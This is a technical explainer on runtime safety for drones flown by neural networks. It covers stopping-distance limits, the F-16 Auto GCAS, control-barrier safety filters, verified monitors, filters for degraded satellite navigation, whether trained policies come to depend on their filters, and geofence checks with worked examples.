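With 40 metres of sensing range, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², a drone can fly at up to about 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) and still stop within that range. It covers 8.8 metres before it begins to brake and 31.2 metres while braking. With no delay, it could fly at 20 m/s. The same half-second raises the stopping distance of Amazon's MK30 at top speed from about 106 metres to 122. For the radar that Malleo and Ebeido tested on power lines, with a detection range of 10 metres, the delay lowers the maximum safe speed from 10 m/s to 7.8 m/s.

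The braking rate matters as much as the delay. Suppose a tailwind reduces braking from 5 to 4 m/s² while the drone is flying at its calculated limit of 17.7 m/s. Even if the monitor triggers on time and the drone brakes, it hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s. Designers have to calculate the limit from the worst braking they expect, or add a margin, and both make the drone slower.

If a person is part of the recovery, their reaction time counts towards the delay. At three seconds, the speed limit in the example drops to 10 m/s. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) deals with this problem in crewed test flights. Its monitor learns from simulated flights which situations lead to trouble, so it can warn the pilot in time to abort the manoeuvre.

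Real recoveries are often too complicated for a formula, because the drone may be turning, climbing or drifting in the wind. The monitor can then simulate the recovery in flight. At each step it predicts the state $x$ that the network's next command would produce, and from there it simulates, say, braking to a hover. It lets the command through if

$$\varphi(\tau; x) \in C \ \text{ for } 0 \le \tau \le T, \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(T; x) \in C_b$$

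where $\varphi(\tau; x)$ is the simulated state after $\tau$ seconds of recovery, $C$ is the set of permitted states and $C_b$ is a set of states in which the drone can safely remain, such as a hover with enough clearance. If the test fails, the switch selects the recovery function instead. The drone always has a way out because it only enters states for which the monitor has already found one.

That argument assumes that the simulation matches the real drone, and prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the manoeuvre. A hover is safe only while the battery lasts, so a landing procedure must follow it. Hobbs and colleagues point out in their tutorial that if each escape path is checked in advance, the program that proposes the paths need not be trustworthy and could even be a neural network. If it fails to find a new path, the drone can follow the last one that passed the check.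 ASTM's standard is stricter and requires an assured recovery function.

### What fighter aircraft have shown

The best evidence that a monitor and a fixed recovery manoeuvre can save lives comes from crewed aircraft. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US F-16 fighters, the pilot is the untrusted controller. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow during a recovery manoeuvre. If that path is about to come within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g.

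*Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Auto GCAS saved a pilot who lost consciousness on a training flight on 5 May 2016. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the pilot, a student, passed out above Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over during the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground.

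Air Combat Command reports that developers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only failure rates above roughly one in 560 recoveries. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in operational use since September 2014. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it in spring 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

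The system succeeds partly because it guards against a hazard that doesn't move. It finds mountains with GPS and a stored terrain database, as AFRL explains, so it needs no camera or learned perception. Its designers also disabled automatic recovery during landing and aerial refuelling, and at very low speeds. Those exceptions are reasonable for a fighter with a pilot. But a delivery drone is closest to people and wires as it descends into a garden, so a monitor that switched off then would leave the most important part of the flight unprotected.

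### False alarms and returning control

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third, because pilots can switch the system off. In a study of the system, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off.

To find out when an intervention counts as a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they set the limit at 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to pull up without scraping the ground. An intervention after that point is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

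The same measure applies to a drone. If an obstacle appears at a distance $D$, the network has $(D-d)/v$ seconds to avoid it before the monitor must step in. With the numbers used above, this is 2.5 seconds at 10 m/s, about 0.7 seconds at 15 m/s and zero at 17.7 m/s. A fast drone therefore has to brake for every obstacle that appears at the edge of its sensing range, including false detections and obstacles the network was about to steer around.

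False alarms that interrupt deliveries give an operator an incentive to loosen the monitor's thresholds. Frequent checks make these alarms hard to avoid. At ten checks a second, a 12-minute flight has 7,200 checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm in that flight below 1%, the simplest calculation allows a false-alarm rate of only one in 720,000 per check. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor designed to keep the chance of any false alarm over an entire run below a chosen limit. It checks whether a measure of risk keeps falling, or at least doesn't rise, on average, as it should if the system behaves as designed. The guarantee covers only false alarms. Missed detections can cause crashes, and the evidence for how well the monitor detects real problems is experimental.

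After a recovery, the monitor needs a rule for when to return control to the network. An "unlatched" system returns it as soon as the drone is back within the threshold. Suppose the speed limit is 17.7 m/s and the network keeps commanding 20 m/s. The monitor brakes the drone to just under the limit and returns control, the network accelerates, and the monitor brakes again. This repeated switching, called chatter, wears out parts and makes the flight jerky. Designers can reduce it by returning control only at a lower speed, such as 15 m/s, but the cycle will still repeat, more slowly, if the network keeps commanding too high a speed.

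A "latched" system stays in recovery until it meets a separate condition. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, while other systems wait for a person to assess the problem. Some recoveries are final, as in a German Aerospace Center cargo-drone study described by Nagarajan and colleagues, where crossing a geofence ends the flight. The 2017 edition of F3269 suggested treating repeated recoveries in one mission as a sign that the complex function isn't working properly. A drone could follow that advice by returning control once or twice and then landing.

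Gentler interventions also help. Cofer's system for taxiing aircraft can order "slow" before "halt", which gives the network more time to correct its estimate. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used the theory of control barrier functions to gradually blend a pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre. In 14 test scenarios on a modified F-16, the system kept the aircraft within every limit it was set to enforce, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

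### When monitors disagree

Suppose a drone is sinking towards a hillside close to a geofence. The terrain monitor selects a climb straight ahead, which would cross the boundary, and the geofence monitor selects a turn, which would take the drone into the hill. F3269 requires the safety monitor to send the switch one unambiguous choice, based on a clear order of priority, but leaves that order to the designer.

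In NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture, each monitor reports the manoeuvre it needs and the consequence of not making it. A component called the "Moral Compass" then selects the manoeuvre that prevents the worst consequence. It follows rules that people wrote beforehand, which state when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the aircraft. Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one that covers everything, because simple monitors are easier to verify and more robust together.

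Dealing with the worst threat first can mean breaking a lesser limit, as when the drone avoids the hill by crossing the geofence. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids the hill and stays inside the geofence. The US Air Force's Auto ICAS integrates protection against ground and mid-air collisions by discarding any manoeuvre that would avoid another aircraft but hit the ground. AFRL demonstrated it in flight tests in 2017. Hobbs and colleagues note in their tutorial that such integration greatly increases cost and development time, and that how best to combine several recoveries is still a research question.

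A ranking made for fighters would also be wrong for many drones. Hitting the ground is usually the worst outcome for an F-16, but for a drone over an empty field, it may be better than climbing into the path of an airliner. Over a crowd, the ranking changes again. The right ranking therefore depends on what is below and around the drone, and people have to decide it before the flight. This gives them real control, but only over conflicts that somebody anticipated.

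### A hazard analysis of a neural-network autopilot

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines what could go wrong when run-time assurance supervises a learned controller. It studies a hypothetical test called "Have Leash", in which a network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a jet into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A run-time assurance system would prevent collisions and keep the jet inside a geofence. An envelope monitor would check quantities such as airspeed and roll, and give control to a safety pilot on board the jet if any of them left its permitted range. The safety pilot could also take over at any time.

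For each signal between these parts, the researchers asked what would happen if it appeared in the wrong situation, failed to appear, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough. This method finds dangers that arise even when no component breaks. For example, if the envelope monitor's thresholds are tighter than those of the run-time assurance system, a sound avoidance manoeuvre could trip the monitor and end the test. Each layer's limits must therefore fall within those of the next. The researchers also found that if someone sets a new geofence in flight, the jet could be too close to the boundary to stay inside it, so the system needs to check a new fence before accepting it.

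The design's most worrying weakness for a drone is that the network, the run-time assurance system, the envelope monitor and the pilot all receive the same aircraft position reports. The researchers list the loss of GPS and of other sensing among the events that can lead to both a collision and an airspace violation, and they call for checks on whether each reported value is reasonable. If a fault prevents the run-time assurance system from correcting a dangerous command, the system must send an error signal that automatically gives the pilot control.

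In the test aircraft, that last layer is the pilot, who, unlike the other layers, can look out of the window. A delivery drone flying beyond visual line of sight has nobody on board, and a flight coordinator on the ground may be looking at the same wrong position on a screen. The analysis was also a paper exercise, so it can show where failures might begin but not how often they would occur.

### Proving that the monitor is correct

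Relying on a monitor instead of the network only helps if the monitor is trustworthy. Monitors are usually small programs, which makes mathematical proof practical. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool for checking monitors written in Copilot, a language that NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer writes a rule in Copilot, and a compiler translates it into the C code that runs on the aircraft. CopilotVerifier then proves that the rule and the C code raise the same alarms at every time step for every possible input, and that the code either cannot crash or crashes only where the original rule would.

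The tool uses a proof by induction, showing that the two programs start in matching states and that one step from any matching pair leads to another. The tool found several errors in the compiler. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1, although Copilot defines it as 0. A monitor that relied on that function could have raised an alarm at the wrong moment. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors checked this way on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

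The tool still relies on Clang, a widely used C compiler, to translate the code faithfully, and it checks a version compiled without the usual speed optimisations. More importantly, it cannot check whether the engineer wrote the right rule. The proof will succeed even if the rule uses a braking rate of 5 m/s² and the drone can brake at only 4 m/s².

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) examines whether a monitor raises an alarm in every dangerous situation and in no safe one. Its method can search for missed and false alarms up to a chosen number of steps ahead. But it needs a probabilistic model of the system and of what the sensors report, so its results depend on how accurate that model is. If the model doesn't include wires, for example, the method cannot find cases where the monitor fails to warn of one.

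### When the monitor itself needs learned perception

All of this assumes that the monitor has an accurate distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from the same network that steers the drone, and the network misses a wire, the monitor will miss it too. It will apply the stopping-distance formula correctly and still let the drone continue. Cofer asks the underlying question of whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

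For some tasks, conventional monitors can check a learned model's output. In Cofer's demonstration, a network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway or taxiway. One monitor calculated the same quantity from GPS, another from inertial sensors, and a third from the images with conventional edge and pattern detection. A selector used whichever estimate had the highest confidence. To provoke errors, the team used poorly trained networks, including one trained only on morning images and tested at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This was possible because a runway is in a known place and there are several conventional ways to measure the distance to its centre line.

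No such alternatives exist for an unmapped wire. In Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk's tests, the classic edge detector found far fewer wire pixels than the learned one, so it would be a poor check on the learned detector. F3269 allows unassured data into the monitor once the input manager has checked it for consistency, but a missed wire passes that check unless another sensor detects it. Proving the monitor's code correct doesn't help either, since the code is working as intended.

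The objection is right about unmapped obstacles but much weaker for limits on the drone's own motion. A monitor can check speed, tilt, height above mapped terrain and distance to a boundary without using a network to recognise anything, provided that the position estimate doesn't come from a learned component.

One response is to accept a monitor that sees only part of the situation and to put a number on the remaining risk. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) does this in a way that applies to a whole class of models that might propose the commands. It assigns a probability $\eta$ to a failure of the assumptions behind the safety argument, and a limit $\alpha_t$ to the risk that the monitor approves an unsafe command at step $t$. Adding the risks limits the total for a flight of $T$ steps:

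$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le \eta + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t$$

Even if $\eta$ is zero and each check has a one-in-a-million risk, the risks from 7,200 checks add up to 0.7% per flight, or as many as seven unsafe flights a day at a site that launches 1,000. The true figure could be far lower, because a network that misses a wire in one image tends to miss it in the next, and the sum counts each miss separately. But to guarantee at most one unsafe flight in a million with this sum, the risk per check would have to be about one in seven billion, which no realistic set of test images could demonstrate.

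A more practical response is to base the speed limit on what a trusted sensor can detect. If radar is the only trusted sensor for power lines and its reliable range is 10 metres, the drone should fly at no more than 7.8 m/s (28 km/h) wherever there might be lines, even if the camera network can usually spot them from farther away. The network can still choose a smoother route, but if it misses a wire that the radar detects, the drone can still avoid a crash. The limit is about a quarter of the 117 km/h at which the MK30 can cruise. It does not protect against wires too thin for the radar to detect, and under the standard's own rule the drone should not fly where it might meet them.

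## Safety filters that correct a learned model's commands or inputs

A safety filter corrects only the unsafe part of a network's command, and leaves the command unchanged if it already meets a safety condition. If a network steers a drone diagonally towards a wall, for example, the filter slows only the motion towards the wall. A monitor that can only switch to a recovery function would brake the drone to a hover, which also stops the safe motion along the wall.

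### The barrier condition

The usual condition uses a function $h(s)$ of the drone's state $s$, which includes its position and speed. Engineers choose $h$ to be positive when the drone is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set contains all states with $h(s) \ge 0$. For a drone near a wall, $h$ could be the distance to the wall.

If the filter only required $h$ to stay positive, the drone could fly at full speed until it was too late to stop. The filter therefore also limits how quickly $h$ may shrink:

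$$h(s_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the current state, and $s_{k+1}$ is the state that a command would produce one time step later. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining margin that the drone may use up in one step. If $h$ starts positive and every command meets the condition, $h$ never becomes negative. If every safe state has at least one command that meets the condition, $h$ is a control barrier function.

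Suppose a drone flies at a wall at 10 m/s and the filter works in one-second steps. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the drone may cover at most half the remaining distance each second, so the filter starts to slow it 20 metres from the wall. With $\gamma = 0.2$, it starts at 50 metres, so a smaller $\gamma$ is stricter. The filter acts earlier and more gently than a switching monitor, which, with a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², would intervene 15 metres from the wall and brake as hard as the drone could.

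Among all the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the network's command $u_{\text{net}}$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{net}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_k)$$

If the drone is 10 metres from the wall and $\gamma$ is 0.5, it may approach at no more than 5 m/s. Given a command to fly at 8 m/s towards the wall and 6 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 5 m/s and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged.

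### Finding a function that suits the aircraft

The hard part is finding an $h$ that always leaves the aircraft a usable command. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) shows this problem in simulation. The paper's first $h$ combined the aircraft's distance from a hazard with its speed towards it. When another aircraft approached from the right, the filter made the simulated aircraft accelerate and climb, which avoided a collision. But in front of a vertical geofence, the filter slowed the aircraft to a stop, which a fixed-wing aircraft cannot do in the air.

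The aircraft should have turned, but it has to roll first. The function did not include the roll angle, so the filter did not change the roll command. The team added a term that lowers $h$ when the actual rate of turn differs from the rate needed for safety. With this term, the aircraft turned left to avoid the other aircraft, then turned right and flew parallel to the fence.

The mathematical guarantee in that work assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command, however large. Real engines and control surfaces have limits, and the team tuned its filter to keep commands reasonable in the simulations. To handle several safety limits at once, Molnar and colleagues merge them into a single function that stays close to the smallest of the individual margins. They note that nobody has yet established general conditions under which the merged function always leaves a command that satisfies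 every limit. Merging the limits does not remove conflicts between them, such as those that arise between a terrain monitor and a geofence monitor.

### Blending with a backup: racing drones and an F-16

Another way to get a usable $h$ is to calculate it in flight from a backup manoeuvre. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, put such a filter on a microcontroller weighing 10 grams. At each step it simulates the drone braking to a hover, much like the simulated recoveries described earlier, and sets $h$ to the smallest margin along the way. A switching system would wait until this margin reached zero. The racing-drone filter instead mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

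$$u = \lambda\, u_{\text{pilot}} + (1-\lambda)\, u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - e^{-\beta h / v}$$

Here $v$ is the speed towards the boundary and $\beta$ sets how late the filter intervenes. $\lambda$ is close to 1 far from the boundary, where the pilot has full control, and falls to zero at the boundary, where only the backup acts. Dividing by the speed makes the filter start early for a fast drone without restricting a slow one unnecessarily. The backup also has to push the drone slightly back from the boundary, because otherwise the pilot could get stuck there with no control.

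In one outdoor test, the pilot flew at a virtual barrier at 104 km/h and tried to push through it. The drone began to brake 15 metres from the barrier and came no closer than 1.7 metres. It braked at roughly 30 m/s², six times the rate assumed above for a delivery drone. At the delivery drone's rate, stopping from the same speed would have taken more than 80 metres. In another test, the pilot sent no commands while the drone was 70 metres up, to simulate a lost radio connection. The drone fell at up to 60 km/h before the filter stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground.

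This kind of blending takes little computation, about a third of a millisecond per step, but it doesn't make the smallest possible correction. Near a boundary it weakens all of the pilot's commands, including those to fly along the boundary. A filter that solves the minimisation problem above allows fast flight along the boundary. However, in the team's pendulum simulation, such a filter began to oscillate when they tuned it to approach the limit quickly.

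Singletary and colleagues used the same blending in the F-16 tests mentioned earlier. The flights took place between 9 and 20 September 2024, and the team published the results in 2026. The aircraft, VISTA, can fly under the control of an AI system, but a human pilot gave the commands in every test. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which keeps the aircraft clear of both altitude limits and a geofence.

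For the altitude test, the team set a floor at 18,700 feet (5,700 metres) and a ceiling at 22,700 feet (6,900 metres). The pilot tried to break through both, but the aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot kept some control throughout. In a geofence test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll the aircraft towards the forbidden side. The filter took almost complete control and held the aircraft parallel to the fence. In the longest test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break a combination of limits for ten minutes without crossing the fence or the floor.

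The flights also showed some flaws. The g-forces measured on board exceeded their limits by fractions of a g. The team had enforced those limits by capping the command, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than their model of it and overshot the cap. While the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. A stronger backup would reduce the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. The filter also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. Singletary is also chief executive of 3Laws, which develops safety technology for robots.

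A pilot who deliberately tries to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a badly wrong network, because the guarantee doesn't depend on where the commands come from. But every limit in these tests concerned the aircraft's own motion or its position relative to a line on a map, and the tests assumed the navigation data was correct. If the position is wrong, $h$ is wrong too, and the filter can let unsafe commands through.

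### Filtering commands or observations when positions are wrong

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two safety filters in simulation, using a learned policy that keeps drones apart but is given wrong positions. One filter corrects the policy's commands, and the other corrects its observations.

The simulated traffic resembled parcel delivery, with about 65 drones per episode on crossing and merging routes of about 10 km. The drones had the speed range of Amazon's MK30 and cruised at 20 m/s. Each broadcast its position and speed to the others. Once a second, the policy commanded each drone to hold its speed or change it by 2.57 m/s in either direction. The drones could not turn or climb to avoid each other. Two drones passing within 100 metres counted as a near mid-air collision. The policy was trained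 by reinforcement learning with accurate positions, and near mid-air collisions were rare under those conditions.

The researchers then degraded the satellite navigation data by a level $R$ between 0 and 1. At level $R$, the error could reach $60R$ metres along each horizontal axis and $2R$ m/s in speed. An imagined adversary chose the errors to make approaching drones look farther apart, or as if they were flying away from each other.

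Both filters first work out the most dangerous situation that fits the reported data. For an assumed maximum degradation $R_{\max}$, they shift the drones in each pair towards each other by the largest error it allows. With $R_{\max} = 0.7$, each drone moves by 42 metres along each axis. The observation filter gives these worst-case positions and speeds to the policy and uses the command it returns. The action filter gives the policy the uncorrected data, checks all three possible commands against the barrier condition in the worst-case situation, and selects the permitted command closest to the policy's choice. If no command meets the condition, it selects the one that comes closest to meeting it.

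The barrier function is

$$h = |r|^2 - D^2 + \alpha\,(r \cdot v)$$

where $r$ is the position of one drone relative to the other, $v$ is its relative velocity and $D$ is the 100-metre standard. The product $r \cdot v$ is negative when the drones are closing on each other, and $\alpha$, in seconds, sets how much that counts.

Suppose two drones are 200 metres apart and fly straight at each other at 20 m/s each, with $\alpha = 1$ s and $\gamma = 0.5$. The closing speed is 40 m/s, so $h = 40{,}000 - 10{,}000 - 8{,}000 = 22{,}000$. One second later $h$ must be at least 11,000. The filter on one drone compares its options, assuming that the other drone holds its speed:

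| Command | Distance after one second | New value of $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 160 m | 9,200 |
| Slow down by 2.57 m/s | 162.6 m | about 10,340 |
| Required | | at least 11,000 |

Speeding up would be worse still, so no available command is enough. If both drones slowed down, $h$ would be about 11,500 and the condition would hold, but neither filter can assume the other drone will slow down. Even slowing both would only delay a collision, because the simulated drones could not fly slower than 7.5 m/s and two of them on the same line would eventually meet whatever they did. For drones that can only change speed, this $h$ is not a true control barrier function in a head-on encounter, because from some safe states they cannot avoid a collision.

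On crossing routes, slowing down can work, and the study found that the drones almost always had a command that met the condition. Even so, the rates of near mid-air collision with the action filter were statistically indistinguishable from those of the policy alone. The observation filter made a large difference. The table gives near mid-air collisions per episode with $R_{\max} = 0.7$.

| Actual degradation $R$ | Policy alone | With observation filter |
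|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over the levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average reduction was 90%, and the average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres. The observation filter seemed to do harm when navigation was accurate, but each setting ran for only 100 episodes, so that difference is between about two events and eight. The reductions at higher levels come from larger differences, such as 31 events against one.

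Zongo and Wei attribute the contrast to a difference in time horizon. The barrier condition covers only the next second, while the policy learned in training to resolve an encounter over many steps. For example, it might hold its speed now and still slow down in time later. An action filter that overrides one of those steps can disrupt the whole sequence. The observation filter leaves the sequence intact and makes the policy start it earlier.

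Other results fit this explanation. When the researchers raised $\alpha$ to 20 seconds, the action filter reacted to approaching drones at much greater distances and performed worse than the policy alone. The observation filter performed about equally well with every value of $\alpha$ they tried. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the action filter overrode nearly every command at low levels of degradation but did not improve results.

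The explanation may be incomplete, though. If the condition had held at every step for the drones' true positions, drones that started far apart could not, in principle, have come within 100 metres of each other. The condition must have failed at some point, and averages reveal little about where. A 10 km route at 20 m/s takes about 500 one-second decisions, so 65 drones make more than 30,000 decisions per episode. At 0.24 near mid-air collisions per episode, that is about one per 135,000 decisions. Dead ends like the one in the example could be too rare to show up in the averages and still account for some of these events.

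The study doesn't show that action filters fail in general, because its barrier function was hand-designed, the policy had trained without it, and the three speed commands allowed only coarse corrections. A filter that could also order a turn or a climb would have more ways to keep the drone safe.

The observation filter needs a good estimate of the worst navigation error. With $R_{\max} = 0.1$, it helped little once the actual degradation reached 0.25. With $R_{\max} = 1$, it caused more near mid-air collisions than the policy alone when navigation was accurate. Zongo and Wei suggest values of 0.7 to 1 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs, but a drone's route may cross both. Zongo and Wei also assumed correct headings, and an adversary who could falsify them might make a head-on encounter look like a harmless crossing. The filter's extra caution also slows traffic, but they did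 not measure by how much.

More importantly for certification, the observation filter leaves the final decision to the network, so its benefit depends on the network responding sensibly to pessimistic observations, which may include situations absent from its training. An action filter can guarantee that each command meets a stated condition whatever the network does, as long as such a command exists and the assumed error is large enough. A drone could use both, with cautious observations for everyday decisions and a simple trusted monitor that intervenes at the last moment, but the study didn't test that combination.

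### Whether a policy comes to depend on its filter

Developers can also leave a filter on while a policy trains. This prevents crashes during trial and error and lets the policy adapt to the corrections. However, the policy may not learn to avoid dangerous commands, because the filter always intervenes before they have consequences.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, some with a safety filter and some without, then tested each with the filter on and off. Policies trained with the filter sometimes came to depend on it, and the result varied even between policies that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Penalising the policy whenever the filter intervened made dependence less likely.

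In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a filter based on a control barrier function. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. They trained some policies with the filter alone, and others with both the filter and a safety reward that favoured commands the filter would not need to change. The table shows how often policies from the two studies succeeded.

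| Task | Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | Filter only | 92% | 34% |
| | Filter and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | Filter only | 50% | 44% |
| | Filter and penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Navigation among obstacles (Yang and colleagues) | Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| | Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

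In the navigation task, a policy trained with neither the filter nor the safety reward succeeded 51.4% of the time. Training with the filter alone therefore produced a policy that did worse, once the filter was removed, than one trained with neither. A policy trained with the safety reward and no filter reached 91.9%, so the reward seems to account for nearly all of the safe behaviour that remained without the filter. The filter helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. A policy trained with both the filter and the reward then succeeded in 91.7% of tests without the filter, compared with 87.6% for one trained with the reward alone.

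Yang and colleagues argue that a policy trained with both can operate without the filter, and their humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. In simulation, however, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. Removing it may make sense for a robot whose noisy sensors and limited computing power make a filter hard to run, but the higher failure rate is a reason to keep it on a drone flying over houses.

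Success rates can also hide a policy's dependence on its filter. In another of Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments, policies trained with a filter but no penalty succeeded 85% of the time with the filter and 83% without it. But without the filter, they broke a safety limit in about two-thirds of all time steps. Policies trained with a penalty broke a limit about once per run.

How the training software records a correction also affects what the policy learns. In one version, Hamilton and colleagues recorded the filter's safe command as if the policy had chosen it. With one of the two training methods, the resulting policies kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the filter, but for only 65 on average without it. They also found that filters that switch at the last moment disturbed learning less than filters that make small corrections, probably because the policy could explore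 more before the filter intervened. Filters that are gentler in flight may therefore be worse for training.

A model's dependence on its safety filter matters less if the filter always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a filter does not reduce performance in the long run, provided that the same filter stays on afterwards. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every command that would make a failure unavoidable and changes no others. In tests with a simulated car, a filter that simulated a backup manoeuvre before approving each command allowed no safety violations during training. A filter based on a learned estimate of safety allowed some, though fewer than occurred in ordinary training.

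Recent work mostly builds on that approach. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in operation, so that the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through its filter and evaluates the two together. Training with the filter might help with the disrupted manoeuvres that Zongo and Wei describe, since their policy was trained without the action filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a filter on a drifting car made fewer corrections as training went on. That is encouraging, but a low number of corrections doesn't show how the car would behave without the filter.

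This approach makes the filter essential. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a policy trained behind a filter does not have the filter's guarantee on its own. It proposes alternating between training steps that improve performance and steps that move the policy's own commands towards safe ones. Until such methods have been shown to work on drones, a drone whose filter fails in flight should switch from the learned policy to a recovery function that depends on neither the policy nor the filter, such as a conventional landing routine.

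## Geofencing: keeping the drone inside permitted airspace

Geofences mainly guard against entry into forbidden airspace, the second of the two harms. A geofence is one of the simpler limits to put around a learned model because the software can check it using only the drone's position and a list of coordinates, without recognising anything in a camera image. A safety filter can enforce the fence with a barrier function, as in the F-16 tests, but many drones use a simple geometric check and a preset response.

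### Keep-in fences, keep-out fences and height limits

A keep-in fence surrounds the area where the drone may fly, and a keep-out fence surrounds an area it must not enter. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) calls the combination a dual fence. A delivery drone could have a keep-in fence along its route and keep-out fences around the schools inside that fence. Some fences are permanent, such as those around airports and prisons. Software can also create fences during a flight, such as a sphere around another drone.

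Geofences usually need a height limit too, and the protection it gives depends on where height is measured from. A drone that takes off from the top of a 100-metre hill and stays within 120 metres of its take-off height can end up 220 metres above the valley floor, where it is more likely to meet a light aircraft. To measure its height above the ground directly below, the drone needs a terrain map or a sensor with enough range to reach the ground.

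### Testing whether the drone is inside

The simplest fence is a circle, and the drone is inside if its distance from the centre is less than the radius. But circles fit most places badly. The smallest circle around an airfield 3 km long and 500 metres wide covers nearly five times the airfield's area.

Designers represent irregular areas as polygons, and a common way to check whether the drone is inside one is ray casting. The software draws a line from the drone in one direction, say due east, and counts how many of the polygon's edges it crosses. The drone is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. This works because each crossing takes the line from inside to outside or back, and the far end of the line is always outside.

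Suppose a keep-in fence measures 300 metres from west to east and 200 metres from south to north, with a notch 100 metres square in the middle of its north side to exclude a school. In metres east and north of the south-west corner, its corners are (0, 0), (300, 0), (300, 200), (200, 200), (200, 100), (100, 100), (100, 200) and (0, 200).

| Drone's position | Edges crossed by a line due east | Count | Result |
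|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 150), west of the school | At 100, 200 and 300 m | 3 | Inside |
| (150, 150), over the school | At 200 and 300 m | 2 | Outside |
| (150, 50), south of the school | At 300 m | 1 | Inside |

For a drone at $(x, y)$ and an edge from $(x_1, y_1)$ to $(x_2, y_2)$, the software counts a crossing if exactly one end of the edge lies north of the drone and

$$x < x_1 + \frac{(y - y_1)(x_2 - x_1)}{y_2 - y_1}$$

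which means that the line meets the edge east of the drone. A corner exactly level with the drone counts as south of it, so the line never counts the same corner twice.

On the low-cost drone that Vagal and colleagues built, each check for a geofence violation took about 0.27 seconds. A drone flying at 20 m/s travels more than 5 metres in that time.

### How wide the buffer must be

A drone that starts to brake at the fence will stop beyond it, so a fence needs a buffer. The stopping distance used earlier for obstacles gives most of the buffer's width, and the possible position error $e$ adds the rest:

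$$b = e + vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose a drone's position estimate may be wrong by 10 metres, its system takes 1 second to react and it brakes at 4 m/s². If it flies straight towards the fence at 20 m/s, the buffer must be 10 + 20 + 50 = 80 metres wide. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so it makes up most of the buffer for a fast drone such as Amazon's MK30.

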